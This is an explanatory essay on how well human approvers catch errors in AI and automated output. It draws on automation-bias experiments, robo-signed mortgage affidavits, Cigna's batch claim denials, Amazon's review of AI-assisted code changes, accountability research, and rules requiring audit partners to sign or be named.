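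Many of the missed errors in this experiment did not result from rubber-stamping. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions to spot. On average, they spent almost a minute on each table, and just as long on those they got wrong as on those they got right. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, which fits Beck and colleagues' view that most were already trying.

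The experiment also found no sign that people become less careful after the AI makes a good first impression. For some workers, the AI's first three figures were all correct, and for others they were all wrong. Both groups performed about equally well on the remaining seven. But three correct figures may be too few to make anyone complacent, and an approver at work might see hundreds in a row.

### More work than time

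Suppose a careful review takes six minutes and an approver has six hours a day for reviewing. They can carefully review 60 items a day. If an AI system sends them 400, they have 54 seconds for each. Reviewing all 400 carefully would take 40 hours, so the organisation would need seven approvers.

A single approver could read 60 items properly and approve the other 340 unread. If they chose the 60 at random, even a flawless review would catch only 15% of the errors on average. Skimming all 400 for 54 seconds each would be better only if it caught more than 15% of the errors. That might be realistic for misspelled names but not for errors that can only be found by opening another document.

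Too little time can make a check impossible, though extra time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch more errors. If it takes two minutes to open a patient's record and find the relevant test result, someone who approves a draft after 54 seconds can't have checked that result.

### Signing in bulk

A well-known case of mass approval comes from US mortgage lending. In many states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home, and it supports its case with an affidavit in which an employee swears that they personally know what the loan records contain. In 2010, it emerged that employees of several large mortgage companies had been signing these affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which would have left him about a minute for each if he did nothing else in a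 40-hour week.

Most of the claims about missed payments were apparently true. In *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), US banking regulators examined about 2,800 files from 14 mortgage companies and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But they also found some repossessions that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had recently filed for bankruptcy or had legal protection as a member of the armed forces. To catch these exceptions, a signer would have had to look at the file rather than rely on knowing that most borrowers were in arrears.

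In 2012, the five largest mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion over robo-signing and other abuses. The signatures had given courts little assurance about individual cases, but investigators could trace them.

Signing can be even faster when a computer prepares the decisions. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to former employees, the system compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two don't match Cigna's list. A Cigna doctor then rejects the flagged claims in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

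Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes per claim.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test in a letter that stated the test was not medically necessary and carried a medical director's signature. The director had rejected about 60,000 claims in a single month. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed twice, and an independent reviewer who read his records found that the test had been justified. One successful appeal doesn't show how many of the other rejections were wrong, and neither would the total number of successful appeals, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

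Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna (2023) said in a press release that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. In another statement, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, it said that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm and that similar reviews are standard in the industry. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna rejects a claim.

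Patients have sued Cigna. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was necessary. In August 2026, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asking the court for more time. They proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the patients can sue as a group.

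If the former employees are right, the fast signature helped to create the long queue of claims facing Cigna's doctors, rather than resulting from it. Rejecting a claim on medical grounds normally costs an insurer up to a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. A signature that took about a second made those claims worth rejecting. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna would have to hire many more doctors if they were to review each rejection.

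Managers can also discourage approvers from taking their time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day reviewed files that nurses had prepared, and found some with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day said that correcting this avoided an almost certain rejection. Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on their decisions, and Day said that her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Under that pressure, stopping to fix an error could count against a doctor even when it helped the patient.

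### Code review and the dispute at Amazon

Software companies face a similar problem with volume, because AI tools let programmers write code faster than their colleagues can review it. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programmers' productivity, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually has to approve. The average pull request was 154% larger, and reviews took 91% longer.

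If reviewers had spent all of that extra time reading, their total reviewing work would have almost quadrupled. More likely, many changes waited longer for someone to look at them. The comparison also can't prove that AI caused the increases, since teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in other ways.

Companies may respond to failures by requiring more approvals. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note describing a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that, according to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

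Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, including a reported rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both the original claims and Amazon's denial.

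Other documents suggest that Amazon did tighten its procedures in some way. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a note in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that the measures were temporary and covered about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect customers. These measures could be consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied whether or not anyone used AI. The briefing note may also have described a plan that Amazon never carried out.

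Some commentators nevertheless treated the sign-off rule as settled. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers, and it advises other businesses to require senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect critical functions.

Such a review may not have prevented the one incident that Amazon attributes to an AI tool. A senior engineer might have recognised the mistake in the proposed change, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date or asked where the advice had come from. Amazon instead blames the damage on its systems, which allowed one team's error to spread further than it should have.

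A rule like the one the Financial Times described would also add to senior engineers' workload. Suppose one of them approves changes for five colleagues, who each submit four a day. At 15 minutes per change, reviewing them takes five hours a day. If AI tools double the number of changes, it takes ten, and the senior engineer must either make colleagues wait or read faster.

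## Do reviewers check more carefully when they are held accountable?

Accountability can make people check more carefully, mostly when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached their decision. In an experiment on hiring, reminding people that a decision was their responsibility did not make them check more. Many sign-offs do little more than give people that reminder.

### When accountability improves judgement

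The psychologists Lerner and Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The effect is strongest when the audience also cares about accuracy, is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason for asking, and wants to know how people reached their judgement rather than to get a particular result.

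The timing of accountability matters because people tend to defend an answer once they have committed to it. Reviewers who know before deciding that they will be questioned can look for weak points while they are still free to change their minds. An approver who gets a surprise request for an explanation months after signing can only justify what they did.

When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest way to satisfy it is to say what it wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to. Similarly, making an approver answer to a manager who obviously wants a product released by Friday could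 make the approver more likely to sign off on it.

In an interview with the journalist Julie Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good."

Many experiments have studied accountability, but few resemble an approver's job. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska et al., 2019) reviewed 266 of them and found many benefits for individual decisions, but cautioned that the findings don't always carry over to public administration. About 83% of this research took place in laboratories, and 73% used students.

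*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) tested professional regulators and students on a case with incomplete and conflicting information. Accountability improved the regulators' judgement process. It affected how long they took, helped them recall the facts, and kept them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. These are signs of more careful work, but they don't show what share of errors a reviewer would catch. The regulators were also more accurate than the students, which fits the earlier evidence that expertise helps.

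### Answering for the process or for the result

Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer only for how it turned out. A doctor under process accountability might have to explain which parts of a patient's record they compared with an AI-drafted reply, whereas under outcome accountability nobody would ask unless the patient came to harm.

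Most experiments favour process accountability over outcome accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014), Patil, Vieider and Tetlock list studies in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and become less likely to keep investing in a failing project just because of what they had already spent. One proposed explanation is that outcome accountability makes people so stressed that they think rigidly, whereas people under process accountability feel safe if they follow a defensible procedure. Another is that holding people accountable for accuracy gives them no guidance on how to achieve it.

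Outcome accountability can also encourage people to protect themselves in ways that don't require examining the work more closely. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how professional forecasters may stick to the consensus because their employer can't fire everyone. An approver could similarly decide it is safer to agree with an AI system that all their colleagues follow. If the organisation punishes only bad approvals, the safest choice may instead be to reject anything slightly unusual.

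Approvers may also feel outcome accountability too rarely for it to affect their daily work. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, an approver who caught one error in three let 40 wrong outputs through. If one in a hundred of those led to a complaint traced back to the approver, they would hear about one mistake for every 2,500 outputs. At 60 outputs a day, that is about once every two months.

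People can satisfy process accountability with paperwork. Tetlock and Mellers warn that it can turn into a bureaucratic ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. Laboratory results may understate this danger. Patil and colleagues point out that participants usually didn't know which procedures the evaluator would consider good, so they had to think of a defence that would convince almost anyone. Employees usually do know, because their organisation has told them. If an approver only has to show a completed checklist, they can fill it in without checking the output carefully.

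Many of the experiments treated the two groups differently in other ways. People under process accountability typically expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that the researchers respected their views. People under outcome accountability often just received a bonus for good results. Patil and colleagues think this difference may explain some of the advantage of process accountability. The wording of the request could also matter, for example whether people read "we ask that you explain" or "you will be required to explain".

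Which kind of accountability works better may also depend on the task. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment by de Langhe and colleagues in which outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required weighing many features together. Checking a figure against a table is closer to a simple analytical task, while judging the tone of a letter to a grieving family is closer to weighing many features together.

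### Catching more errors or objecting more often

Accountability might lead approvers to catch more errors without making them any better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three equally skilled analysts judging, from the same ambiguous evidence, which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. One analyst will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a weapons programme, while the others want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Pressure from above can change how much evidence each analyst demands even if it does not improve their ability to interpret it.

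Approvers face the same trade-off. Suppose that the levels of suspicion an approver feels follow a bell curve for right outputs and another of equal spread for wrong ones. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, by one standard deviation (a measure of a curve's spread). If the approver rejects everything that looks at least 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious than the average right output, they will reject 31% of the wrong outputs and 7% of the right ones.

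Accountability could make this approver more nervous, so that they reject anything more than half a standard deviation above the average right output. Or it could make them examine the work more closely, so that wrong outputs stand out by two standard deviations instead of one. With 60 wrong outputs in 1,000, the results would be:

| Approver | Wrong outputs caught (of 60) | Right outputs rejected (of 940) |
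|---|---|---|
| Before accountability | 19 | 63 |
| More nervous | 41 | 290 |
| Examines the work more closely | 41 | 63 |

The catch rate rises to 69% for both approvers, but the nervous one sends back more than four times as many good outputs. An organisation that tested its approvers only with planted errors could not tell the two apart.

An approver who checks more closely can also reject too much if they overestimate their own judgement. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people received a rule for making predictions. Participants who were accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow it and tried to find something better. That is useful when the rule is poor. But if an AI is right 94% of the time, an approver who replaces its answers with their own will do harm unless they can tell which 6% are wrong.

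### Experiments with machine aids

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the experiment closest to this question. It used a simulated flight task much like the one in Skitka's NASA report. The researchers held four groups of students accountable for different things: their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses to events, the speed of their responses, or how well they tracked the moving target. A fifth group was not held accountable.

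Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Students held accountable for speed or tracking did not show the same improvement.

People direct their effort to whatever they have to answer for, so feeling watched isn't enough to make them check carefully. If an organisation names an approver but measures only turnaround time, as Cigna did when it tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on decisions, the approver is in practice accountable for speed, even if they formally sign off on accuracy.

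Extra effort could help the students a lot because they could catch the aid's errors by checking the gauges and map, without becoming more suspicious of all its output. Most people who approve AI work have nothing as definite to check it against.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

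This suggests that accountability may protect people from a poor aid. But the result is fragile, because each of the four groups had only about 13 students, assuming they were of equal size. An aid that fails 40% of the time also gives people constant reminders to check it. Approvers of modern AI work may see a long run of correct outputs first, and this experiment doesn't show that accountability would keep them alert through it.

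In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier studies of accountability and automation, one by Skitka and colleagues and one by Shah and Bliss. In both, a researcher acting as an authority figure was present, whereas an approver at work usually has nobody nearby. Wilkins therefore ran a small test without an authority figure, in which forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed no data was being collected.

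The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the partner and in both players' scores, but not on the other eight measures, including how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. If accountability had no effect and the 11 measures were independent, at least one would still differ significantly by chance about 43% of the time, though three significant differences would be unlikely. However, the three measures that differed were closely connected, since sharing resources can affect both scores. The game also measured cooperation rather than error-checking.

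Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most experiments are short. An approver may sign every working day for years, and the evidence over periods that long comes from auditing rather than from experiments with machine aids.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on some of the pilots had no significant effect on their performance.

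The pilots who said they felt strongly accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less automation bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable.

The correlation doesn't show that a rule could make pilots check more carefully by making them feel accountable. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who had flown well may also have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable afterwards. The researchers had also tried to create accountability from outside, with no clear result.

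That null result isn't conclusive either. If the pilots were split evenly, there were only about a dozen in each group, so the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about one standard deviation. Pilots also learn throughout their careers that they are responsible for the safety of the aircraft, so being asked to explain themselves to an experimenter may have added little. Students in a psychology laboratory have much less reason to care about a simulated gauge. If this explains the different results, formal accountability will add least for doctors, lawyers and other professionals who already feel answerable for their work, and more for people who wouldn't otherwise feel responsible for the outcome.

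### Responsibility or knowledge of the errors

Telling people about the mistakes a system makes may work better than telling them they are responsible. In *Check the Box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023), people chose between job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. One group received general information, another learned the system could make errors, and a third learned they were responsible for the decision.

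People who learned about the errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly than those who received only general information, but people who learned about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Across the experiment, participants who checked more also tended to pick more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, so it doesn't mean that the warning about errors led to better choices.

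An older experiment in Skitka's NASA report supports the same conclusion. Three groups of students used the flight simulator. The first group was told that they could verify the aid's directions, and the second that they must. The third group was also told that they must, but their instructions explained how people come to rely too much on automated aids and described the two kinds of error this causes.

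| Instructions | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically clear difference, and even with it, students followed 43% of the wrong directions. Displaying "Verify" next to every direction didn't help, and none of the instructions reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no direction.

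Many sign-off rules resemble the second set of instructions because they require a person to verify the work without describing the errors to expect. Qazi and colleagues' trial showed that general training is no guarantee either, so a warning may need to be more specific, such as telling a doctor that the drafting tool tends to omit "as needed" from prescriptions.

### Does the signature itself matter?

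These experiments varied what people were told or expected, rather than whether they signed anything. Signing might have a separate effect by making people think about what they are promising.

A once-famous finding seemed to support this idea. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people filled in a form more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top before starting than if they signed at the bottom. Their evidence included a field study of car-insurance customers reporting their mileage. Government agencies started moving the signature line to the top of their forms.

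The finding didn't hold up. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five original authors, found no benefit from signing first in five related experiments with 4,559 people, or in a close repeat, with 1,235 people, of one of the original experiments. In 2021, the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

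The failed replications show that moving a signature from the bottom of a form to the top is unlikely to make people more honest. They compared only two places to sign, so they don't show that signatures have no effect. One of the original experiments also included a group that didn't sign at all, but the paper has been retracted, so its results can't settle the question.

The experiments were also about lying, which is different from missing an error. Customers who understate their mileage know the true figure or could read it off the dashboard. An approver who overlooks an invented citation usually believes the work is fine, so being more honest wouldn't help them find it. A signature could matter more for someone tempted to certify a file they have never opened, though the robo-signed mortgage affidavits showed that it may not be enough.

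### What helps with AI-written answers

A more recent experiment with language models reduced people's reliance on wrong answers without holding anyone accountable. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people use a language model's responses to answer factual questions. People relied more on a response when it included an explanation, whether the response was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong responses when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

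An organisation that asks its AI to explain each output to help the approver could therefore make wrong outputs more persuasive. Asking for sources is safer. An attentive reader can also notice contradictions in an answer, but a wrong answer won't necessarily contain any.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for good results made no difference. That doesn't rule out a benefit from process accountability, which requires reviewers to explain how they reached their decisions.

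Process accountability and sources might work well together. If a lawyer knows that a colleague will ask which page of a judgment supports a quotation, the lawyer has a reason to open the judgment, and a link makes that quick. Kim and colleagues varied what the model's responses contained but not whether people had to justify relying on them, so they did not test this combination.

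## Did audits improve when partners had to be named?

Several countries have required audit partners to sign their reports or be publicly named, but audits haven't clearly improved as a result. The first study of the UK's signature rule found better audits afterwards. A later study of the same rule found worse accounts, and studies with comparison groups in the Netherlands, the United States and Canada found little or no change. All these studies could have missed a modest improvement, because nobody outside an audit can see how many errors the auditor caught.

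Even so, these rules provide the best real-world evidence of how naming the approver affects an approval. Partners were approving accounts long before they had to be named, so researchers can compare similar audits with and without the name.

### What an engagement partner does

A company prepares its own accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them. The firm gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no error big enough to mislead investors, which is less than a guarantee.

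The engagement partner leads the audit team and takes responsibility for the overall quality of the audit, according to the standard quoted in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *3062 Engagement Leader Responsibilities for Audit Quality*. The partner also supervises the team, reviews its work and decides what to do about the errors it finds. If staff discover that a company has counted $2 million of next year's sales in this year's profit, the partner can insist on a correction or accept the error as too small to matter.

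Audit partners delegate most of the detailed checking to middle managers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). Like someone who approves AI output, a partner vouches for work that others have mostly done.

### How researchers judge audits from outside

Investors see the finished accounts and the auditor's report, but not what share of misstatements the auditor catches, so researchers look for indirect signs of it in the published figures.

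The most common sign is **abnormal accruals**. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet turned into cash. If a company delivers goods in December and gets paid in February, the sale counts towards December's profit. Managers have to estimate some accruals, for example by guessing how many customers will never pay, and they can skew these estimates to flatter the results. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales growth, and call the rest abnormal. Large abnormal accruals may mean that the auditor was too lenient, or only that the company had an unusual year.

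Researchers also count companies that **just meet an earnings target**. If analysts expect a profit of 50 cents a share and suspiciously many companies report 50 or 51, some of them have probably nudged their figures up, which a tougher auditor might have prevented.

**Misstatements** are more direct evidence. When a company later has to correct its accounts, which accountants call a restatement, the auditor had approved wrong figures. But restatements are slow to appear. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) puts the average time between the start of a misstated period and the announcement at 786 days. Serious restatements are also rare, at about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to *Data Points* (2025) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. Researchers who can't wait for restatements use the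 F-score, a formula that estimates from the accounts how likely a misstatement is.

An auditor can issue a **qualified opinion**, which states that the accounts are reliable except for a particular problem. More qualified opinions could mean that auditors are catching more errors, or only that they are more nervous.

### Signatures in the UK and the Netherlands

A 2006 European Union directive required audit partners to sign their reports. The UK implemented it through the Companies Act 2006, which required the partner in charge to sign in their own name on behalf of the firm, starting with financial years that ended in April 2009 or later. UK law states that signing does not increase a partner's civil liability.

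In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) found several improvements in the first year of the requirement. Abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies just met an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports. Audit fees rose significantly, perhaps because partners had their teams do more work or because firms charged more for the added risk to their partners' reputations.

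The rule took effect during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. A client that looked sound in 2007 could be close to collapse by 2009 and might have received a qualified report whether or not the partner signed.

To allow for this, Carcello and Li also compared UK companies with a matched sample of US companies and with companies in other European countries. The results still generally pointed to better audits in the UK. But this comparison removes the effect of the crisis only if the crisis affected accounts in all the countries in the same way. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, point out that other requirements of the Companies Act, which didn't apply to companies abroad, were also coming into force.

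A later study, *The facade of accountability* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It compares UK companies with companies in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier. Relative to those markets, abnormal accruals in the UK rose after the rule. So did "real earnings management", which means changing business decisions to improve reported profit, for example by offering customers big discounts in December. The study attributes the increases to companies using the signature as a show of accountability while they continued to manipulate their earnings. However, the comparison can't show companies' motives, and an auditor has no grounds to object to a genuine discount.

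Other UK evidence is more favourable. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, compared the UK with France, Germany and the Netherlands over a longer period, from two years before the rule to two years after it. Analysts' profit forecasts for UK companies became more accurate, and Liu attributes part of this to better audits. However, forecasts reflect the auditor's work less directly than the accounts do.

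The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures before it introduced a requirement under the same EU directive. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the change, using the UK, which introduced its rule at a different time, as a second comparison. They found no substantial change on several measures. Their statistical tests suggested they would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

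### The US rule

In the US, partners sign audit reports with the firm's name. In 2009, the PCAOB suggested that they sign their own names. It expected this to make partners feel more accountable and to let investors see who was responsible for each audit.

Investor groups liked the idea, but accounting firms did not. They argued that partners already answered to their firms, to inspectors and to the courts, and that investors might mistake a team's work for one person's. They also feared lawsuits. Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reports that firms warned the law might treat a named partner as an expert who had certified the report. One large firm suggested also naming some of its leaders, to show that the whole firm stood behind the audit.

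*Docket 029* lists the PCAOB's successive concessions. In 2011 it proposed printing the partner's name in the audit report without a signature, and in 2015 it moved the name to a separate document called Form AP. The final version, Rule 3211, applies to audit reports issued from 31 January 2017. Firms must normally file the form within 35 days of the report first appearing in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The PCAOB then publishes the name in a searchable database.

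Another partner or an officer of the firm can sign Form AP, so the partner identified on it may never sign anything in their own name. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member, supported the rule as a compromise. He had wanted partners to sign the audit report "as opposed to simply being identified in a newly developed form".

The rule is useful to researchers because it changed little apart from letting the public find out which partner approved the accounts. Partners were already approving them, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) states that the rule did not alter what auditors have to do in an audit.

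The first results looked good. In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) compared the first year under the rule with the year before and found that audit quality rose, auditors finished sooner, and fees went up.

### Separating the rule from other changes

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of everything else that changed between the two years. Cunningham and colleagues started with a similar comparison, using samples of up to 3,226 companies. Abnormal accruals fell, the F-score suggested fewer misstatements, and fees rose. One measure got worse, as auditors seemed to be wrong more often about companies' internal controls, their procedures for preventing accounting errors.

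They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that the rule affected. Suppose abnormal accruals fall from 8% to 7% of assets at companies whose partners the rule has newly named, and from 7.5% to 6.7% over the same period at companies whose partners' names were already public.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
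|---|---|---|---|
| Partners newly named | 8.0% | 7.0% | −1.0 |
| Partners already known | 7.5% | 6.7% | −0.8 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the rule's effect is 0.2 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would put the effect at one full percentage point, but 0.8 points of that change also occurred where the partner's name was already known.

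The two groups can start at different levels, as they do here. The method assumes only that they would have changed by the same amount without the rule. That can't be observed, so Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the groups had changed by similar amounts the year before, and found that they had in the main US comparisons.

The researchers used three comparison groups, each with a different weakness:

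- **Companies that had already identified their partner** at the annual shareholders' meeting and in material on their websites. If the new database put more pressure on partners than a mention at a meeting, these partners felt it too, and the comparison would understate the rule's effect.
- **Companies with audit reports from the seven months before the rule took effect.** Their partners could expect to be in the database the following year, so some may already have been taking extra care.
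- **UK companies**, whose partners had been signing since 2009. They operate under different laws, and some of the US measures were not available for them.

Eight of the nine quality measures showed no significant change relative to the two US groups. The ninth, how promptly companies recognised bad news in their profits, improved relative to both groups, although accounting researchers disagree about whether the standard test for it works. The UK comparison covered fewer measures and showed no significant change.

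An insignificant result doesn't rule out a real effect, so the researchers also checked how large an effect would be consistent with their data. For each insignificant measure, the 95% confidence interval excluded effects bigger than a third of a standard deviation. For abnormal accruals, in the comparison with companies that had already identified their partner, the interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Li also worked on the UK study with Carcello, where the estimated fall was 0.041, more than twice the largest fall in that range.

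An effect as large as the UK estimate therefore looks unlikely in the US, but a smaller one is possible. These figures are shares of a company's total assets, so a fall of 0.019 at a company with $1 billion in assets would mean $19 million less in unexplained accruals.

Audit fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already identified their partner, but not relative to the other two groups. If the increase was real, clients may have paid for extra checking, or for procedures that partners added to protect themselves but that found nothing.

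### Longer periods and other ways of naming

Cunningham and colleagues covered only the first year. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021) extends the comparison to three years before and after the rule. It reports that audit quality improved within the US data, but it found no statistically significant effect when UK companies were the comparison group.

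The same study shows how hard the measures are to interpret. It treats fewer restatements as a sign of better audits, yet suggests that restatements rose in the first year because auditors had become more independent and were exposing more errors. Both readings are reasonable, but if either a rise or a fall can count as an improvement, restatements alone can't show whether audits improved.

*Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (Dao, Xu and Liu, 2019) found lower abnormal accruals at companies whose audit partner was publicly named. According to the 2021 study, the data came from 2013 to 2016, when US companies could choose whether to disclose the name. Companies that chose to disclose it may already have had better audits.

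Canada provides a better test because three ways of identifying partners took effect there at different times and for different companies. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number in the report. Later, Canadian companies also listed in the US came under the Form AP rule, and auditors of companies not listed there had to name the partner in the report itself. Bédard and colleagues could therefore compare Canadian companies whose auditors otherwise worked under essentially the same rules.

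They ran four tests, one for each format and one for the long-term effect of the permit number, with eight quality measures in each. Only three of the 32 results were significant, all of them improvements. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or more significant results about a fifth of the time if all 32 were independent.

### Why the results disagree

The table sets the main studies side by side.

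| Study | What the rule required | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | UK signature | US and other European companies | Better |
| *The facade of accountability* | UK signature | Four European markets | Worse |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch signature | UK companies | No substantial change |
| Burke and colleagues | US separate form | The year before | Better |
| Cunningham and colleagues | US separate form | Two US groups and UK companies | Mostly no change |
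| Bédard and colleagues | Three Canadian formats | Other Canadian companies | Mostly no change |

**Signing may work better than being listed** on a form that few people read, as Harris and several investor groups believed. That would explain the gap between the first UK study and the US results, but not the Dutch results, where partners did sign. Printing the partner's name in the report also made no widespread difference in Canada, although a printed name isn't quite a signature.

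Another is that **US partners were already accountable**. Aobdia and Petacchi's working paper *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners* studied a period when the public didn't know which partner had led which audit. Even then, a restatement led to partner changes, both at the company concerned and at the partner's other clients. Those other clients may not have known about the restatement, so the accounting firms were probably making the changes, which they could do without a public database of who led each audit.

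If this were the full explanation, naming should have helped more in Canada, where Bédard and colleagues describe auditor regulation as less strict than in the US, but it didn't visibly do so. Canadian partners still faced inspections and their own firms' quality controls, though, so the Canadian results can't show what naming does where nobody was checking before.

Short study periods don't explain much, because the three-year US study and the long-term Canadian test also found no clear benefit. However, the Canadian test covered only the permit number, probably the weakest of the three formats because readers have to look it up.

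**Weak measures** are a more serious problem. Suppose 6% of companies' draft accounts contain a serious error and auditors catch half of these errors. Then 3% of published accounts are wrong, which is close to the rate of serious restatements. If naming partners raised the catch rate to 60%, that share would fall to 2.4%. Among 3,000 companies, restatements would drop from 90 to 72, which researchers couldn't confidently distinguish from chance. Accruals and earnings targets are even less direct signs of what an auditor caught. Studies like these could therefore easily miss a ten-point rise in the catch rate, an improvement that an organisation would welcome in checks of its AI outputs.

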